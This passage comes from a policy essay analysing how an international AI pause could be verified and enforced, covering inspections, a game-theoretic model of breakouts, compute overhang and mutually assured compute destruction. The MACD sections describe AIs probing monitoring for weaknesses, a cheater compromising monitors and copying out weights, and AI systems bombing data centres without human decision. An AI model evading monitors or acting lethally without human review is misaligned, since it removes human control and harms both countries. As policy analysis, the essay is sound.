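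The comparison understates how hard it would be to cheat on a halt, because a covert project would need researchers, data and many failed experiments as well as one long training run, all in secret. But supporters of a halt can't rely on Plan A's 667-to-one ratio. They need a separate argument that the hidden chips would be too few to build anything decisive before inspectors found them.

### What inspectors could not see

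Inspectors can't detect research ideas by looking for heat or heavy electricity use. Scher and Thiergart include monitoring where AI researchers work among their methods, which might reveal that a group of specialists had disappeared into a government laboratory, but not what they had discovered. Controls on chips help indirectly if researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on compute, and so thought it unlikely that a small laboratory would find a way to build superintelligence with little compute.

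If a laboratory found such a method anyway, inspectors would be looking for much smaller sites. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. As the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of the tasks they examined to become impossible. Alexander writes that deals between countries that don't trust each other “become impossible” once university hardware is enough for a violation.

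Military sites are another difficulty, because armies and intelligence agencies also use data centres, and a government could train models there if these were exempt. The Oxford report recommends keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't have to enter them, but armed forces might well refuse to move their chips. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of effort. A halt wouldn't necessarily need such rules, since a drone can carry a model that already exists.

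Even good instruments produce evidence that people have to interpret. A failed hash might mean that somebody cheated, or that a stray particle changed one bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one check in a million failed for a harmless reason, inspectors would face several false alarms a day. A government that treated each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but if it got used to dismissing them, a real cheater could pass off a violation as another harmless error.

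Cankaya warns against acting on ambiguous evidence, citing the confident but mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. He proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the owner discloses more and more until both sides can tell an error from a violation. He leaves the details open, and they are partly political. The opposite mistake, dismissing evidence of a real violation, is at least as likely. Plan A describes ways its own proposal could fail, and in many of them the monitoring works but officials explain the warnings away because they want the deal or the technology to succeed.

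### Can a country afford to be open enough?

Verification can also put the inspected country at risk. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though both would save money, because a country has to reveal information about its forces to prove that it is complying, and its rival can use that information to attack it or exploit its weaknesses. When detecting cheating requires more openness than a country can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both governments want one and neither intends to cheat. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government had reason to fear that what inspectors learned would help the United States choose bombing targets.

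A register of AI chips would also be a list of targets, and Mutually Assured Compute Destruction depends on each side having such a list. Listing the largest data centres would reveal little, because satellites can already find them. Their contents are more sensitive, because an inspector who copied a model's weights could give a rival the product of an entire training run, and one who saw how an army used AI might learn its plans.

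Harack and colleagues call this conflict the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and much of their report is about how to reduce it. Sealed checks would help because the other government would learn only whether a particular calculation was permitted. AI may be easier to inspect than missiles in this respect, since a computer can examine secret data and report one word about it. The checks would still have to be extremely secure. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the sealed computers could matter, and that every additional site with such computers is another place where something could leak.

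A government that considered even this too risky could switch off the data centre instead. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that it drew no power, which would reveal almost nothing about its past use. A full halt is therefore easier to reconcile with secrecy than a slowdown like Plan A, which requires inspectors to judge ongoing work. However, the country would lose everything its chips were providing, including services that the agreement would have allowed.

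Neither sealed checks nor switched-off data centres help much with undeclared sites. To show that a suspicious building contains no AI chips, a government has to let someone look inside, and the building may be a military base or an intelligence centre with good reason for secrecy. A government might therefore refuse whether or not it was hiding chips. The veto on challenge inspections in MIRI's draft would protect it in either case, while the majority vote in the book's draft could force it to admit inspectors. Washington would have to accept the same rule for its own bases that it wanted for China's.

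## Does a pause become harder to keep the longer it lasts?

Inspections can deter a breakout only if they uncover it while the other country still has time to respond. In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan argues that this time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. A breakout in the second year would take less time to succeed than one in the first, even if neither country's models had improved in between. He also calculates when an agreement would stop holding, though the dates depend heavily on numbers he had to assume.

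### How long does a halted leader stay ahead?

Gan starts with a leader that is six months ahead and pauses alone. The follower keeps advancing through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the follower is far behind and has much to copy. It slows as the follower catches up, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close.

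In the simplest version of the model, a halted leader stays ahead for

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. δG₀/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from research when the leader stops. The larger this ratio is, the longer the lead lasts.

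Suppose the gap is 100 points. Before the halt the follower gains about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from research, so it is six months behind. After the leader stops, copying slows as the gap narrows. Six months later the follower still has 31 points to go, and it needs another six months to close them. A follower that gained all 16.7 points a month from its own research would catch up in six months.

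Gan took both the six-month lead and the year it lasts from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, and worked backwards to find how much copying these figures imply. In his full model, where the follower's research speeds up as its chips and models improve, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share, but ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models is consistent with a high one.

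If the share really is that high, stopping leaks would delay China's catch-up more than slowing the growth of its computing power. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the model, it stays ahead indefinitely if it uses about 0.86% of its compute to improve its models, because the follower's research is much slower. But slowing at the wrong time could be worse than racing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals for domestic regulation, argues that time matters most late in development, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader late in development. If the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises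 the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up just when both countries have their most dangerous systems.

A mutual pause avoids this problem. If both countries stop for a year and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27%, and after a two-year pause it falls to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country safely builds AI better than top human experts. If the other country still has to go through the same dangerous stretch of development, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79%.

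### When would cheating pay?

Gan next asks whether two governments would keep to a mutual pause. He gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two countries split the value of control equally if both pause or both race. He sets the risk of catastrophe at 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

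| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race, but they still want to win, and each would do best by cheating and getting away with it.

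If a country discovers a breakout in time, it resumes development and both end up with 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because waiting would leave the injured country with only 0.6. To make this threat effective, the two countries pay for monitoring. Gan measures it by how often it would uncover a breakout in progress, in findings per month. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Compared with a race, an undiscovered breakout gains a country 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and a mutual pause gains it 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5.
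2. Cheating therefore pays only if the chance of escaping discovery is greater than 1.5/2.2, or 68%.
3. Discoveries come at random. With *m* findings a month and a response window of *w* months, the chance of escaping discovery is e^(−mw). To bring it down to 68%, *m* × *w* has to reach ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months on average.
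5. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

In general, an agreement is possible only if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating doesn't outweigh what either country gains from cooperating. Even then, an agreement isn't guaranteed, because if each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating in this sense, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The deterrent is the 32% chance of losing the benefits of the pause. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, the weakest monitoring that deters a breakout would take about 31 months on average to detect one. A government that tried anyway, because it misjudged the odds or liked to gamble, would probably succeed.

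China hawks would want much better protection than the governments in this example would pay for. Limiting the chance of a successful breakout at the start of the pause to 10% would require monitoring that produces 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the most that either country would fund. Even if each country spent its entire gain from the pause on inspections, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time.

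### How more chips shorten the window

During the pause, capability and the gap between the countries stay the same, but the number of chips grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A secret project that began after two years would do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day.

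The window shrinks by only about half over that time because extra chips don't speed up copying. Inspections still have to become more intensive to deter a breakout, because inspectors have less time to find one.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
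| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth, so both governments would rather race. At month 24 they could still deter each other, but paying for the monitoring would leave them with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from a race.

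Governments that judged their safety by the gap between American and Chinese models would not anticipate this, because the gap would be the same on every date in the table. A fixed standard for detection would also fail, because inspectors who could be sure of finding a breakout within ten months would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

### What would move the date?

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
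|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The injured country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its progress from copying, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
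| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring matters a great deal, so research on cheaper inspections could prolong a pause more than a larger American lead would. The figure of 31.8 months probably understates the benefit, because Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before development resumes anyway.

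The main example sets the restart delay at zero, which is one of its less realistic assumptions. A government would first have to agree that the other side had cheated, and then its companies would have to reassemble their research teams and move chips back from serving customers. Even a two-month delay, which seems optimistic, shortens the agreement to less than a year.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. If the follower commits to as much of it as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and the window can shrink to 5.44 months before the agreement fails. But inspectors would have to check that the work was really about safety. Gan finds that the commitment remains worthwhile as long as it raises the cost of monitoring by less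 than 27%. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research apart, because most research will probably improve both safety and capability. It would instead make companies publish the work, so that passing off capability research as safety research gave them no advantage over their rivals.

A rival is harder to deter from cheating when it is more equal to the leader. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy the leader's work, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original price, but at half the price they could at least begin a pause. Export controls that keep China short of chips therefore make a pause easier to sustain, as long as China still gains enough from the pause to stay in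 it. If the leader would win 60% of control in a race, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement ends before the end of its third month.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also chose the cost of monitoring, which affects the date more than almost any other input. He took the length of full-speed development and its 75% risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both speed and risk. The paper is a single-author preprint, and reviewers may find problems with it.

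The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the governments think AI is. The risks in the payoff table are milder than those in the scenario from which Gan took his other figures, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a three-year pause 2.3% of the time. With those numbers, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the leader's threat to resume becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

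Greater fear of AI makes a pause easier to keep when both governments share it, because then neither wants to cheat. But if one is too frightened to resume development and the other still wants to win, the second can cheat without expecting the first to resume in response.

Gan's most questionable assumption is that the pause is lost once the follower passes the frozen frontier. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. A breakout would matter only if China could use a temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack or a war. If the danger is that China will be first to a much more powerful AI, an American government could discover the breakout very late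 and still get there first.

Gan's model leaves out some things that would make the agreement less durable. It counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the danger of showing a rival one's data centres, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It also leaves out false alarms. On the other hand, it treats each decision as a single round, and governments that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to cooperate. They could also tighten inspections as the window shrank.

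The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The window shrinks in every variant that has one, because a project with more chips works faster. This assumes that compute keeps growing, and a fourfold increase every year is a lot to expect during a halt, when companies couldn't use new chips to train better models. Even without a halt, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow, since larger projects take longer to build and investors want returns before they pay for the next one.

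### What would the clock mean for Plan A and MIRI's treaty?

In Plan A's second pause, from 2035 to 2040, compute grows by 26% to 100% a year, much more slowly than Gan assumes. In his example, the agreement fails when the follower's research capacity has roughly tripled. Under Plan A's limits, that would take about three to nine and a half years. A five-year pause falls within this range, so whether it lasts could depend on the growth limit.

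Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the window from the start. By 2040 China would have 57% as much compute as the United States, and it would have little need to copy research in secret because the research would be published. Gan's formula for such a rival implies that an agreement could begin only if China were about eight months behind. That is near the present gap, which Plan A aims to eliminate.

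If the two countries had equally good models, either could take the lead on the first day of a breakout. Whether an agreement held would then depend on how large a lead was decisive. If a cheater needed to get six months ahead, Gan finds that no agreement could hold between countries that were also equal in compute. If it needed to get twelve months ahead, the agreement would last until month 12.4 at the faster rate of compute growth he considers. His game doesn't include MACD, the threat Plan A relies on, which is stronger than a return to racing.

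MIRI's treaty is meant to last for decades if necessary, so growth in chips is a more serious problem for it. If Gan is right that this growth makes a pause harder to keep, the treaty's optional cap on chip production should be compulsory. Otherwise the two governments would have to agree on a cap later, when one of them might already be benefiting from the growth.

### How fast would a new race be?

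Gan asks how soon one country could cheat, while Forethought, a research organisation, asks what would happen if Plan A collapsed and everybody raced again. The answer depends on the compute overhang, the chips and methods that accumulate during a pause. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under Plan A, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster (5 × 5) and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

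These speeds are probably too high. A reader of Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. If such waiting accounts for only a tenth of the original year, or about 36 days, an explosion in 2033 would take about seven weeks instead of two, and one in 2040 a little over five weeks instead of a day. Another reader pointed out that today's models acquire deep new skills only through retraining, which is much slower than generating ideas.

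Even seven weeks would leave governments far less time than a year would. The threat to respond would also be weaker, because a government that took a month to confirm a breakout and another month to act would be too late. Each government would know this and might break out first for fear that the other was about to.

The overhang includes more than chips. Forethought notes that a cheater could immediately use all the published methods that regulators had banned. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might use a simple pause on training to stockpile training data, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. More countries and companies would also become able to start an intelligence explosion.

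How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if the true risk is 10% because a chip shortage would prevent any explosion, a failed deal could leave the world in much more danger than no deal, since Plan A would have removed the shortage.

### Freeze the chips or the algorithms?

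Forethought suggests the reverse of Plan A: stop making new AI chips and building chip factories, but let software improve slowly. If the deal failed, there would be no vast stock of new chips to speed up the race. Plan A* takes a similar approach.

The main argument for growing the hardware instead is that it probably gives safer AI. With plenty of compute, companies can run very large models that reason in ordinary written language, which people or other AIs can check for signs of deception. Developers who had to get more out of a fixed number of chips would be drawn to more efficient designs, including models that reason in strings of internal numbers, sometimes called neuralese, which nobody can read. Forethought accepts that this is a serious drawback, but replies that researchers will have to learn to control such models eventually and could do so with help from the readable ones.

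Software improvements also leak, and a covert project could use any that were published or stolen, whereas new chips in a licensed data centre help only their owner. A hidden site would quickly lose its share of the world's compute under Plan A. If chips were frozen, it would keep that share and could use each new method as it appeared. Forethought would respond by improving security and favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or on the particular chips in legitimate data centres. These precautions are sensible, but nobody knows whether researchers could steer progress that precisely.

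Plan A would hold back algorithms while chips multiply. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion pointed out that this makes any breakthrough in algorithms more dangerous, because there is much more hardware to run it on. One of the plan's authors agreed that some progress in algorithms is inevitable and said that solving alignment without it is probably impossible.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with the hardware freeze because it considers that easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips if unreadable models proved too dangerous, whereas they would have to demolish expensive data centres and factories if Plan A's inspections proved too weak. This argument is good for chips, but software progress is even harder to undo, which is why Plan A relies on hardware. A government that tried the hardware freeze first and then changed its mind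 would have both more chips and better algorithms, which is the most dangerous combination for a new race.

A hardware freeze might not make the agreement last much longer. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold each year. If chips were frozen but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the agreement would last about 24 months instead of 19. This assumes that better algorithms would help a secret project as much as extra chips would.

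The freeze would do much more if progress in software depended on growth in hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model with that dependence to predict the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown at a steady rate since 2019, as has compute. In the model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what supporters of a pause fear, so it can't show that a hardware freeze would prevent one.

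The longest-lasting pause would therefore freeze both, as MIRI's treaty would if its production cap were compulsory. In Gan's model, the response window would then stay above 12 months indefinitely. That is just enough to sustain an agreement even if the leader would win 60% of control in a race, which requires a window of 11.15 months. But the two countries would give up the better AIs that Plan A's supporters want for safety research.

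## What would happen if a country cheated or refused to join?

Detecting a breakout early is useful only if the other country then responds. The threatened responses differ a good deal between proposals, and the table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who relies on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and challenge inspection | MIRI's treaty; Plan A, without fixed procedures | A government can stall or refuse |
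| Sanctions and loss of chips | MIRI's treaty | Slow against a country that already has chips |
| Resumed development by the other side | Gan's model; any pause with a compliance condition | Ends the pause |
| Sabotage | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction; MIRI's treaty | Could start a wider conflict |
| Destruction of data centres | Plan A, through MACD; MIRI's treaty as a last resort | Under MACD, costs the injured country its own data centres |

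MIRI's treaty includes most of the measures on that list. Inspectors could demand access within 24 hours of a credible concern if both Council members agreed. If any country was moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, the others would start with sanctions, then move to cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. Scher and colleagues point out that methods for detecting secret violations don't stop a government that breaks the rules openly, so the treaty needs penalties as well as inspectors.

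Plan A provides very few responses to a violation between talking and destroying data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that two governments about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would first want to know how they would settle smaller disputes, as members of the World Trade Organization do. Suppose inspectors found that a Chinese company had used 5% more compute than it declared. Washington would be unlikely to destroy China's data centres over that, so Beijing could get away with many small violations. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because frightened governments would agree on a lower cap and then exceed it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

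Resuming development is the only response in Gan's model, and probably the first that an American president would consider. It requires no attack and nobody's permission, but it restarts the race that the pause was meant to stop.

### How have governments responded to cheating before?

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had joined it, but secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but couldn't prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then complained mostly in private, partly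 because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections were thorough, but they ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned missile around 2008. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014, and spent the next five years on talks and minor sanctions while Russia deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

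MIRI cites Iran, along with North Korea, as an example of how countries can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology. Iran began a secret uranium enrichment programme in 1985, although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to declare its nuclear material to inspectors. An exile group exposed the main site 17 years later, in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, later wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment for a few years, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Sabotage and sanctions delayed Iran but didn't make it give up enrichment.

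Other governments took about 14 years to get firm evidence in the Soviet case, six years to make a public accusation in the Russian one, and 17 years to learn of Iran's main site. In Gan's main example, the response window is at most 12 months.

Governments should detect cheating on an AI agreement sooner than they did on these agreements. A germ weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips from a few factories, and inspectors would already be in the large data centres. But governments had more time to respond in the earlier cases, because the US nuclear deterrent kept Soviet anthrax and a new Russian missile from giving Moscow a decisive advantage. If a covert AI project produced one, a late response would be useless.

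The three cases are most useful for showing how governments respond once they have evidence of cheating. In each case, they had reasons to wait. They used heavy force only against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and did not bomb Soviet laboratories or Russian missile factories. Like the Soviet Union and Russia, China has nuclear weapons, so an American president who caught it cheating would face the same danger of escalation.

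### Could a coalition hold back a country that stayed out?

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint pointless. Countries that stayed out would cause smaller problems too. Members would have to pay to monitor them, companies based in them could undercut firms that bear the cost of inspections, and a member might secretly move forbidden research there. MIRI also concedes that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't sure they could stop an outside project.

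Its main remedy is to cut off the country's supply of chips. The country would struggle to build its own supply chain, and the chips it already had would wear out. It couldn't easily rent chips abroad either, because inspectors in members' data centres would look for forbidden training by both foreign and domestic customers.

The treaty's ban on research would also apply abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue the work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

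MIRI combines these penalties with rewards. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face trade restrictions, visa bans and a ban on selling AI services to members. Elsewhere, MIRI compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

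This would probably work for years against a medium-sized country with no advanced chip factories. The danger would grow as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needed, though MIRI thinks a country short of compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

China is a much harder case. MIRI's claim that no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips assumes that the United States, China and their close allies have all joined. Astral Codex Ten assumes the same for Plan A when it says the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or states they can tightly control. If China refused to join, it would still have Huawei to design AI chips and SMIC to manufacture them.

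It would also keep the chips it already had. In Plan A's figures for 2029, that means 22.4 million H100-equivalents, 67 times the stock that inspectors might fail to find if China had signed. At the speed and utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, and with every chip training one model, China could do the following:

| Training compute | Time for 22.4 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 50 minutes |
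| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 days |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 52 days |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 17 months |

No real project could use every chip in the country, but even a tenth of them would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in less than two months. If the chips lasted five years, China would have to make about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year to keep its stock from shrinking. It might well fail, but the shortage would take years to have much effect, and China could catch up with a paused United States long before then.

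The economic penalties would also be weaker against China. MIRI expects them to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. If sanctions failed, the coalition would have to choose between giving up on enforcement and attacking a nuclear power.

MIRI's argument therefore covers countries that might overtake the United States and China once those two have a deal. It gives a hawk little reason to pause before China signs, and MIRI itself calls it vital that the countries with the most advanced chips join. The same reasoning applies even more strongly if the United States refuses, since it has far more compute than China.

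### How would Mutually Assured Compute Destruction work?

Plan A would let both countries build enormous numbers of new chips, so it needs a way to take them out of use if the deal fails. Each country would put nearly all its data centres in a third country within easy reach of its rival. In Forethought's example, American data centres go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones go to Canada, next to the United States. A missile strike there would be less likely to start a world war than one on American or Chinese soil.

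American chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending messages and destroy the data centres with bombs. The bombs are needed in case the owner has secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism. Engineers would presumably also let the chips run briefly without messages in case the network failed, and a cheater could use that time.

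The threat has to extend beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, the cheater could quickly replace what it had lost, and if its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Each country would keep a reserve in "cold storage", outside the threat, with about as much compute as the country had before the deal. If these reserves match the world's stock in 2029, carrying out the threat in 2034 would leave the world with less than 0.5% of its compute.

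Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to all this. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats them as convenient geography rather than sovereign countries. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it was an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part is especially hard, as long as the economics work. Investors might object too. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one that dismantling the whole AI chip industry would cause.

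### Would anyone notice, and strike, in time?

The first of Forethought's three challenges is detection. If the compute overhang made an intelligence explosion as fast as Forethought fears, inspectors who needed several days to detect cheating might be too late. That delay would matter less if the explosion took several weeks.

A well-prepared cheater would first compromise the monitoring equipment, then start an intelligence explosion in secret, copying out the model weights and new algorithms as it went. By the time its data centres blew up, it would have a large head start in the race to rebuild. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse such work, but admits that people who want to strengthen the monitoring have to study the same weaknesses.

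The evidence would also be harder to interpret than evidence of a nuclear attack. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles, and each side knows the other can detect them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares an alarm about AI to asking a panel of experts known for disagreeing whether the missiles have been launched.

The second challenge is to destroy the data centres quickly enough. A cheater might fly in troops to defend its data centres and prepare to disrupt the other side's forces. Forethought's proposal would therefore ban each country from keeping any military presence in the region around its own data centres.

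A third power would make cheating harder to stop. If Europe caught up with the frontier, it would presumably put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone, because it would need China to destroy the data centres it couldn't reach. China might instead cheat together with Europe. Plan A aims to spread frontier AI to many countries, which would make this situation more likely.

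### Would either side carry out the threat?

Forethought worries most about the third challenge, which is whether a government would choose to destroy the data centres. Fear of retaliation stops the United States from attacking Russia under nuclear deterrence, but under MACD the same fear discourages countries from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. The United States knows that China can avoid that loss by doing nothing.

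The loss would be huge and certain. By the 2030s, most of the physical economy could depend on the factories and robots that the two sides had promised to destroy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against a decision to destroy them.

A simple calculation shows how dangerous a government would have to think the race was before it carried out the threat. Suppose it thinks that carrying out the threat would leave a 10% chance of catastrophe and destroy most of its economy, which would be as bad as losing 30% of everything it values. Carrying out the threat is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Letting the race continue is worth 1 − r, where r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. So the government should act only if it puts r above 37%. If it put r at 10%, the figure Scher and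 colleagues cite, it would let the race continue. A government that expected the winner to crush it would act at a lower r, but only if destroying the data centres would stop the winner.

Forethought doubts that punishing American cheating would help China, because it would make China's relative position much worse. Plan A would cut the American advantage in compute to less than two to one by 2040, but the advantage would return to ten to one if both countries lost everything outside cold storage.

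But this also means the United States would have more reason to punish China than China would have to punish it. If China cheated, the United States could regain its tenfold advantage by destroying both countries' new data centres. American hawks should find that reassuring, but it gives Beijing less protection and so less reason to sign. The advantage might not last, because Forethought expects China to have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology by then, and thinks China's industrial strength could help it win the race to rebuild.

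Someone might also carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes scenarios in which China does so because its economy depends less on AI chips, or an unstable American president does so on impulse. Friedman warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack, seizure, or destruction during a false alarm. Unlike nuclear forces, these data centres could not survive a first strike and retaliate.

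Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the last chance to question a false alarm. It would also give AI the power to destroy much of both countries' economies, when the two governments signed the agreement because they distrusted AI.

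Good enough verification would make cheating much easier to detect and give a government more time to strike, but it would do much less to make a president choose an economic disaster. One reader of Forethought's post is more optimistic and thinks it would solve most of these problems.

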